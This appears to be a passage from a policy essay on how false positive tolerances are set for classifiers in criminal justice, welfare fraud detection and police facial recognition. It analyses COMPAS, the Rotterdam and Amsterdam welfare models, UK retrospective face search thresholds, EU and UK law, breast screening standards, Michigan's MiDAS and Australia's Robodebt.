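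Pollanen's illustration has ten possible markers and two groups, and 3% of each group will be violent. A violent person is equally likely to have a given marker in either group. A harmless person has a 15% chance of having each marker in the less policed group and a 35% chance in the more policed one. The counts below are for 100,000 people in each group.

| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
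| Violent people flagged, out of 3,000 | 1,872 | 1,872 |
| Harmless people flagged, out of 97,000 | about 1,070 | about 14,360 |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The markers are little more than twice as common among harmless people in the more policed group as in the other group, but the false positive rate is about 13 times as high. A modest rise in the average number of markers per person greatly increases the share of people who reach the threshold, as in Pollanen's example of chance matches.

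The illustration depends on three assumptions: the two groups are equally violent, the tool only counts markers, and extra policing adds markers only to harmless people. The last is the most doubtful, since heavier policing should also lead to more recorded arrests of violent people. Pollanen tests this by raising the probability of each marker among violent people in the more policed group from 68% to 75%. The tool then finds about 72% of them instead of 62%, and the gap in precision narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold. The narrower gap is reassuring, but the 7-point increase is small compared with the 20 points added for harmless people.

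Pollanen's theorem assumes that markers are independent of one another. In that case, adding enough of them would eventually make the tool precise for both groups, provided the threshold separated violent people from harmless ones. A lasting ceiling on precision comes from correlated markers, which add less new information. The illustration allows for some correlation, and real arrest records are certainly correlated.

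As a check, Pollanen compares Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. This fits the model, but Pollanen accepts that it does not show that policing caused the gap. Differences in base rates could produce part of the gap even without unequal policing.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

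When base rates differ, a classifier cannot generally have both the same precision and the same error rates for two groups. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 10% of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Others flagged | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
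| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

If a tool has the same error rates in two groups but the groups reoffend at different rates, its precision will differ between them unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose a group contains P reoffenders and N others, and the tool has sensitivity s and false positive rate q. The tool makes qN wrong flags and sP right ones, a ratio of (q/s) × (N/P). Precision is equal only if this ratio is the same in both groups. When q and s are the same but N/P differs, that requires q to be zero.

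If the share of reoffenders among unflagged people must also match, then by the same argument s must be 100%, so the tool would have to predict perfectly. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proved results of this kind for risk scores, but in *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) traces the conflict to a 1976 paper on tests.

The result became famous because of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk and checked whether police in Broward County, Florida, had rearrested each defendant for any crime. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) as high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

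The tool's makers replied that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest regardless of race. Both sides were right. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these figures imply that the high-risk label was right about 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. The label was therefore wrong slightly more often for white defendants, although white defendants who were not rearrested were about half as likely to receive it as Black defendants who were not rearrested.

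### Which kind of equality matters

The case for equal false positive rates is based on the harm to people who are labeled high-risk but would not be rearrested. Among defendants in Broward County who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get that label. If the label leads to jail, Black defendants suffer much more of the wrongful harm.

Long, a philosopher, argues that equal false positive rates are the wrong goal. In one example, the organisers of a caving trip need to exclude people over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. They exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. A man or woman with a stride that long has an 80% chance of being too tall. Because more men are tall, among people six feet or under this rule might wrongly exclude 50% of the men but only 20% of the women, even though the organisers applied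 the same standard of evidence to everyone.

Equalising the false positive rates would require excluding some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. A court would likewise have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same chance of rearrest. Under the cost rule, this means weighting the same harm differently depending on a person's race. Long adds that if the city gave high-risk defendants cash instead of jailing them, equal false positive rates would require Black defendants to reach a higher score to get the money.

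This is a strong argument if the scores measure the right thing, but COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups will reoffend, but police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. Perfectly calibrated scores for rearrest will average 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking calibration against arrest records cannot reveal this disparity. Long acknowledges that rearrest is a biased measure and does not claim that using COMPAS is fair.

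Requiring equal false positive rates across groups seems a poor rule, but operators should still measure the rate for each group. A large gap shows who is bearing the harm and gives operators reason to look for biased records, collect better evidence or take a milder action. Any cap on individual risk should also apply to each group separately.

### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. The investigations ranged from document checks to home searches. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

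In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues ran the model on two copies of the data that differed only in the characteristics they wanted to test. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone was listed as having poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as having good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many when everyone was listed as a migrant mother as when everyone was listed as a single Dutch man.

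This method shows what the model responds to, but not how often it was wrong about each group. The city would not release the results of past investigations, so the journalists could not calculate false positive rates. Migrant mothers might have broken the rules more often, but the training data make it hard to trust the model on this. Age was its most important input, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random.

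The city changed the inputs four times and then suspended the model in 2021, saying it could not remove the bias. It had written code to check whether some groups were flagged too often, but confirmed that it never used it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder. It wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, without repeating the ethnic profiling of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The model, Smart Check, had 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

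| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that city staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to need investigation, and that difference makes a conflict between the measures unavoidable.

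The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The drawback is that if 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the false positive rate would be about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

To reduce the bias, the data team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and did the reverse for cases that had not. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew, and the city had not checked for that.

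In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

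Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why they fell on different groups. Some of the change may have been due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the true rate of wrong flags had been 10% for both, one group's measured rate would have been at least 22% higher than the other's nearly one time in five. Comparing groups takes many more cases than measuring an average, and comparing combinations of groups takes even more. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, which would leave an average of 50 of the 1,600 applications in each. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants in general could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

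The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that ending the pilot returned the city to this biased process. The council of welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city agreed that the old process was discriminatory, but it had opposed Smart Check as disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

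Opposition to such models has since grown. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission wants the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a "smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality". Stopping the models would leave the bias of human caseworkers in place. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

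## Who sets the tolerance

Whoever controls a classifier's threshold usually decides how many innocent people it may flag, and parliaments rarely do. The decision may be made by a supplier choosing a default setting, staff trying to clear a backlog or an agency head with a savings target. HMRC officials used a workshop to change the process behind the Child Benefit suspensions, and OpenAI wrote its own standard for reporting users to the police. In an unusually well-documented case, British police chiefs raised a threshold because their software was racially biased, then reversed the change about a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

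### The Police National Database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software, supplied by Cognitec, returns the faces that resemble the picture closely enough to pass a threshold. Forces call this retrospective facial recognition. It is separate from London's live cameras, which use a different supplier's software. Police run about 25,000 of these retrospective searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the Cognitec software.

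The National Physical Laboratory carried out that test for the Home Office, which provides the system to police. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, reports that 5.5% of searches for Black subjects returned a false match, compared with 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes the police response to the bias, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches returning any possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed its decision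 the following month.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not know about this for over a year. The dates below come from Wilding and Boffey, from a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, and from the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

| Date | Event |
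|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office receives draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, then order a higher threshold |
| About a month after the order | Police chiefs reverse it |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

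The ICO said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, even though it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout.

### What the forces lost

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500. How serious a loss that would have been depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. We can't tell from the figures Wilding and Boffey quote, which count possible matches rather than correctly identified suspects.

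The laboratory results give the forces some support. If false matches were as rare in real searches as in the test, most of the 14,000 searches would have included the right person, and the higher threshold would have discarded mostly good leads.

In Scotland, however, only about 2% of 4,006 searches led to a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. At that rate, police across the UK would identify about 500 people a month, and well over 13,000 of the 14,000 searches with possible matches would identify nobody. The 3,500 searches that still returned a match at the higher threshold could have included all 500 identifications, or far fewer. The Scottish figure is only a rough guide, because it combines the police database with a separate database of child abuse images and because officers may sometimes fail to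 confirm a correct match.

Police could measure the effect of raising the threshold by rerunning a few thousand old searches with known outcomes at both thresholds. Suppose the higher threshold lost 50 of the 500 monthly identifications and removed the wrong faces returned by 10,000 searches. Some people would still prefer the lower threshold, but they would know that keeping those 50 identifications meant keeping the wrong faces too.

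Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. The answer depends on the same missing comparison.

### The case for relying on human review

The Home Office defends the system on two grounds. First, it says no one acts on a match alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the result, and police must look for other evidence before taking any decision. Second, it says that if the right person is in the database, the software returns that person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use.

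The first ground has some force, because if an operator rejects a wrong face, the person in the photograph never hears about it. A 5.5% rate of false matches therefore does not mean a 5.5% rate of wrongful arrests, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But the software picks the closest faces out of 19 million, so a human reviewer will find the wrong ones hard to reject. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, written for the officials who oversee police forces on the public's behalf, Preston, Lowe and colleagues attribute the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

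Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. The national facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police held Choudhury for nearly 10 hours.

The 99% figure is only a sensitivity, and software that returned all 19 million photographs every time would score 100%.

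The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. In another written answer, *Police*, Jones (2026) said the inspectors would consider whether there had been wrongful arrests. Their findings appeared in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, says the inspectors found that officers sometimes relied on possible matches without enough checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

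According to CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,300 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so the two figures probably describe the same system. If so, the match rate was higher than the 56% recorded before the threshold was raised, which suggests that the stricter setting was never restored. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold they now use.

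### A better algorithm with the same people in charge

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. In December 2025 it planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026 and expected it to be in use that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces will be able to roll it out from 2027. By then more than two years will have passed since the police chiefs learned of the bias.

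A better algorithm may remove most of the conflict between finding suspects and treating groups equally. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says only that the algorithm has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. Someone still has to choose one of those settings and keep to it. The *Summary* leaves later changes to the setting up to the police "as a matter of operational policy". If forces complained again about too few leads, police chiefs could apparently lower the threshold again without asking anyone outside the police.

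### What each decision-maker can see

The people who can change a tolerance often lack the information to judge it.

| Who | How they influence the tolerance | What they can see | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designs the model and suggests settings | Training data and test results | What happens to flagged people |
| Operating staff | Adjust settings and decide how carefully to check | Individual cases and their own workload | Missed cases and differences between groups |
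| Agency head | Approves settings, targets and budgets | Totals and complaints from staff | Wrong flags that nobody reports |
| Regulator | Issues guidance, audits and takes enforcement action | What agencies disclose and what audits find | Tests that agencies keep to themselves |
| Court | Rules on whether a policy or action is lawful | Evidence in the case before it | People who never learned of their flag |
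| Legislature | Sets legal limits and creates regulators | Published reports and consultation responses | Changes to settings from month to month |

In the database case, the complaints came from people who could see the leads they had lost. Most of the people the software wrongly matched presumably never knew about it, so they could not complain.

Responsibility was also split. Jones (2025), in *Police*, explained that the Home Office, which provides the system, commissioned the test so that the forces using it could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality. The police chiefs then led the response. Under this arrangement, a provider can say that it passed on the findings and a force can say that it uses the national system, and neither has to defend a particular error rate in public.

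Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* lists five bodies that help oversee police facial recognition. One of these posts, the biometrics commissioner, was vacant for just under a year before William Webster took over in November 2025. Oversight inside forces can also be weak. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that ICO audits of a sample of forces found mixed compliance with data protection law. Agencies also still write their own standards. McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, describes rules under which Immigration Enforcement sets accuracy thresholds for its own cameras.

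A project can also set a tolerance as a condition for accepting the software. Sky News reported in 2019 on a pilot of the London Counter Fraud Hub, which searched council data for signs of fraud, such as people wrongly claiming a council tax discount for living alone. In the pilot, 80% accuracy counted as acceptable. If that means 80% of flags were right, a system that flagged 5,000 households would have flagged 1,000 of them wrongly. If it means the system sorted 80% of all households correctly, it would misclassify 20,000 of every 100,000 it screened. The second standard would be far too loose, since a program that flagged nobody could meet it. Neither standard covers what may happen to a household after a flag, which a council would need to know before calling any figure acceptable.

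### What the law requires

British law requires public bodies to consider unequal errors but does not say what size of error is acceptable. Under the Equality Act 2010, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty because the force never properly checked whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Court did not accept the supplier's confidentiality about its training data as an excuse, so a force can't leave that check to its supplier. But a force that tests its software, finds a bias and considers it carefully may have shown due regard even if it keeps using the software.

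The *Bridges* judgment also held that the force's policy left officers too much discretion over where to use cameras and whom to look for. The claimants in *Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police* made a similar argument about the Met's policy. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, had spent about 30 minutes proving his identity to officers after a false alert, and Silkie Carlo runs Big Brother Watch. The High Court ruled in April 2026, and the Met has continued to use its cameras. The ruling addressed officers' discretion but did not decide what rate of false alerts is tolerable. It concerned live cameras, not searches of the national database.

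The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed error rates more directly in its 2022 ruling on passenger screening, case C-817/19. Under the EU directive behind the screening, the criteria for flagging travellers should keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified to a minimum. As described earlier, the Court found that at least five in six flags were wrong. It called this fairly substantial, but did not strike the system down or name a share that would be too high. It required staff to review each match individually, by non-automated means, and to pass it to the authorities that might act on it only if they find reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that they treat similar cases alike. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement.

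That protects people by stopping a flag from leading straight to an interrogation, but the Court set no standard for how often reviewers may be wrong.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk systems, including many used in policing and public benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The Act also bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on a retrospective face match.

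Article 5 goes further and bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. An agency that adds some other evidence to the profile can argue that its prediction is not based "solely" on profiling and that the ban does not apply.

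The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits.

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate, which is reasonable because no single rate could suit both a classifier that triggers a letter and one that triggers an arrest. But a law could require every operator to state its own maximum, specify what the rate is a proportion of, and justify it. A duty to be "appropriate" or to show "due regard" lets an operator avoid doing so.

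Britain may soon have a chance to add such a duty. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework and a single independent oversight body. The body will advise on standards and, in extreme cases of non-compliance, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also says that law enforcement technologies must be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. Testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, though, because the police chiefs already had the test results. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plans but asks who will decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable.

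### Standards in medical screening

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Breast screening programmes examine large numbers of women, most of whom are healthy, and recall some for further tests. The 2006 edition of the *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* sets limits on both false alarms and missed cancers. At a woman's first screening, a programme should recall fewer than 7% of women, and ideally fewer than 5%. It should also find at least three times as many cancers as would normally appear in those women in a year.

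Suppose two women in 1,000 would normally develop breast cancer each year. A programme that just met both standards would find six cancers per 1,000 women and recall about 70, so about one in 12 of the women recalled would have cancer. That precision is lower than the invented benefit classifier's, but many people accept it because a recall leads to more scans and perhaps a biopsy before any treatment.

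Using two limits prevents a programme from looking good on one by neglecting the other. A clinic that recalled everyone would find plenty of cancers but fail the recall standard, while one that recalled hardly anyone would fail the detection standard. The Home Office summary for the police database gives a detection figure of over 99% but no limit on false matches. A standard with both limits might require the software to return the right person in at least 95% of searches where that person is in the database, and a wrong person in no more than 1% of searches for any ethnic group (both figures are illustrative). Under such a standard, forces could still have asked for a lower threshold in 2024, but they would have had to ask openly for permission to exceed the 1% limit.

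Screening programmes also separate the people who run them from the people who judge them. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on whether a programme would do more good than harm. With a police equivalent, someone other than the forces that want the leads would make that assessment.

Other parts of the medical model would be harder to copy. A biopsy usually shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a police investigation may never establish who was in the picture. Screening programmes learn about many of their misses because women later develop symptoms and see a doctor, whereas police may never identify a suspect whom the software missed. Women can also decline screening, and those who accept may benefit from it. People in a custody database did not volunteer, and a search of their photographs offers them almost nothing.

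### Experts, voters and the people flagged

Technical experts are the right people to measure error rates, but deciding how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful arrest is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. There is a strong case for leaving that judgement to elected politicians, who answer to the public for both crime and wrongful arrests.

If a majority alone sets the tolerance, it may choose one whose errors fall mostly on other people. Most British voters are white, and white subjects had a false match rate of 0.04%. They could support a low threshold at almost no risk to themselves, while Black people faced a rate more than 100 times as high. A cap on the risk for each group would prevent this, and a legislature should set it before anyone is under pressure to find more suspects.

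Surveys give only general guidance. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that when people named the most important factors in regulating police facial recognition, accuracy came first at 53%, ahead of officer training at 35% and safeguards against bias at 33%. But "accuracy" could mean any of several measures, and the answers don't show how many false matches people would accept. The Home Office drew on a survey of 3,920 adults and also held discussions with under-represented groups, a format that can explore such questions in more depth.

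People who have been wrongly flagged know best how much harm it does, but they are hard to find, and victims of crime are also harmed when a classifier misses suspects. Consultation also has limited value if officials can ignore it. Amsterdam, for example, piloted Smart Check although its council of welfare recipients and advocates opposed it. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a group of academics who responded to the British consultation, recommend building a permanent public advisory function into the new regulator from the start. They point out that the government was announcing an expansion of facial recognition while it was still asking the public about the rules.

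Dividing the decision is probably the most workable arrangement. The legislature would cap the risk of each severe action, for each group. The regulator would check the measurements and approve the operator's threshold, after hearing from people who had been wrongly flagged and from victims of crime. The operator would run the system within those limits. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends a similar division for the law itself, putting general rules in statute and detailed ones in secondary instruments, which are easier to update. The statute should limit error rates and leave scores to the detailed rules, because a score of 0.64 from one supplier's software may mean something quite different from 0.64 from another's.

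Changes to a threshold need their own rule, which could let an operator tighten it immediately but require outside approval to loosen it. Under such a rule, the police chiefs could still have raised the threshold in 2024 as soon as they learned of the bias. To lower it again, they would have had to show the regulator how many correct identifications they were losing. Police might fairly object that a dangerous suspect could escape while the regulator deliberated, so the regulator could allow a temporary reduction for named serious cases, with an end date.

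### Does publishing a threshold help people evade it?

The usual objection to public control, that criminals will learn the threshold and stay below it, is a good one for some systems. A benefit claimant who knows that a rule flags absences of more than 12 weeks can come home after 11. If a fraud score rises sharply when someone reports a change of address, people who know this, including some who have done nothing wrong, may stop reporting changes.

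The argument for keeping the threshold secret is much weaker for facial recognition. A burglar who knows that the threshold is 0.64 has no practical way of producing a score of 0.63, and someone who wants to avoid a match will cover their face whatever the setting. The Met publishes the threshold for each live deployment and still makes arrests, so it is hard to see why the threshold for the national database needs to be secret.

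An agency can publish its tolerance without publishing its rule. Knowing that an agency wrongly suspends up to one in 500 eligible claimants a year does not help anyone commit fraud. If the exact threshold is sensitive, the agency can show it to the regulator and publish only the error rates and the date of each change.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach to passenger screening. At the administrative stage, authorities must tell a traveller enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, but they do not have to reveal the exact criteria. If the traveller sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the traveller unless state security is at risk.

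## Deciding what may follow from a flag

The harm a classifier does depends on what its flags trigger as well as on how often they are wrong. If an agency adds a penalty of four times the overpayment to each repayment demand, 100 wrong demands cost people as much as 500 would without the penalty. In welfare scandals in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, agencies treated weak evidence as proof and left the people they accused to clear themselves.

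### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for unemployment fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. The agency had accused over 40,000 people by August 2015, when it stopped letting the software decide fraud cases. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026) reports that the agency had also laid off a third of its staff, including almost all of its fraud investigators. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they thought was too harsh on claimants.

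That remark comes from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which also sets out how a typical case went:

1. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer had not listed pay week by week, the software spread the quarter's total evenly over 13 weeks, so anyone who had worked for part of the quarter and claimed benefits for the rest seemed to have done both at once. (An employer's complaint, for example that a claimant had quit, could also start a case.)
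2. The software sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits.
3. A decision tree produced the result. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, had committed intentional fraud. So had anyone who ticked "I needed the money", even if they denied giving false information.
4. The agency demanded the overpayment back with interest, plus a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times if it was more.
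5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency took tax refunds and then wages.

One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which looks very much like an average. The agency charged her $4,706 for overpaid benefits and $18,824 as a penalty. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the method but does not show that she was innocent.)

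Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intentionally misrepresented or concealed something. MiDAS could not determine intent, so its flags were at best evidence that the agency had paid too much.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The figures come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the counts of reversals are calculated from the percentages in it.

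| How the agency first decided the case | Fraud findings | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the widely reported 93% error rate for MiDAS came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The later figures are better because they cover all the findings that nobody appealed.

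According to the agency, most of the reversed fraud findings involved people who had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. Reviewers overturned every finding that relied on a claimant's failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. So MiDAS was probably much better at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud. If the agency had used the flags only to ask questions and recover proven overpayments, far fewer would have led to wrongful action.

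Some of the accused had been eligible all along. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people in his position could sue the state for damages.

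Three months later the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, limited to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared it, which works out at an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency's 2017 review had covered nearly 50,000 people, but the agency had never collected anything from many of them. The settlement's cut-off date also excluded people who had lost money earlier.

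### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government tried to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. To make the comparison, it often divided the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

Take a casual worker who earned A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights the worker had no job, claimed a benefit and correctly reported earning nothing. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (The real rules were more complicated.)

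| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |

The government had paid A$7,150, so averaging produces a debt of A$5,525. The worker owes nothing.

Averaging can go wrong even for people who claim all year. If the same worker had stayed on the benefit throughout, the correct total would still be A$7,150, because the payment would have fallen to zero in the working fortnights. Averaging puts the entitlement at A$125 a fortnight, or A$3,250 over 26 fortnights, which creates a false debt of A$3,900. The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on unemployment benefits have irregular work. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter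 Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, said he had warned about the problem in 2017 and had thought at the time that officials could not possibly be doing this.

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not give anyone a score, so officials had no threshold to raise and no model to retrain. Anyone could have found the fault with simple arithmetic before the first letter went out. A gap between two sets of records was a reasonable ground for asking an employer what it had paid and when, but the government used it as the basis of a debt.

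Robodebt also left the recipient to disprove the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that people had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Yet the department had the power to make others hand over those records, and the law required it to calculate entitlement from what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

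Estimates of robodebt's scale differ. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023) gives 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) gives at least A$1.763 billion claimed from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid back roughly A$751 million. The Court counted only debts based on averaged tax records, which may explain why its number of people is lower. Its figures imply an average demand of about A$4,100 per person. The government admitted in that case that it had no proper legal basis for these debts.

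A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also found that the department's use of income averaging did not produce accurate results.

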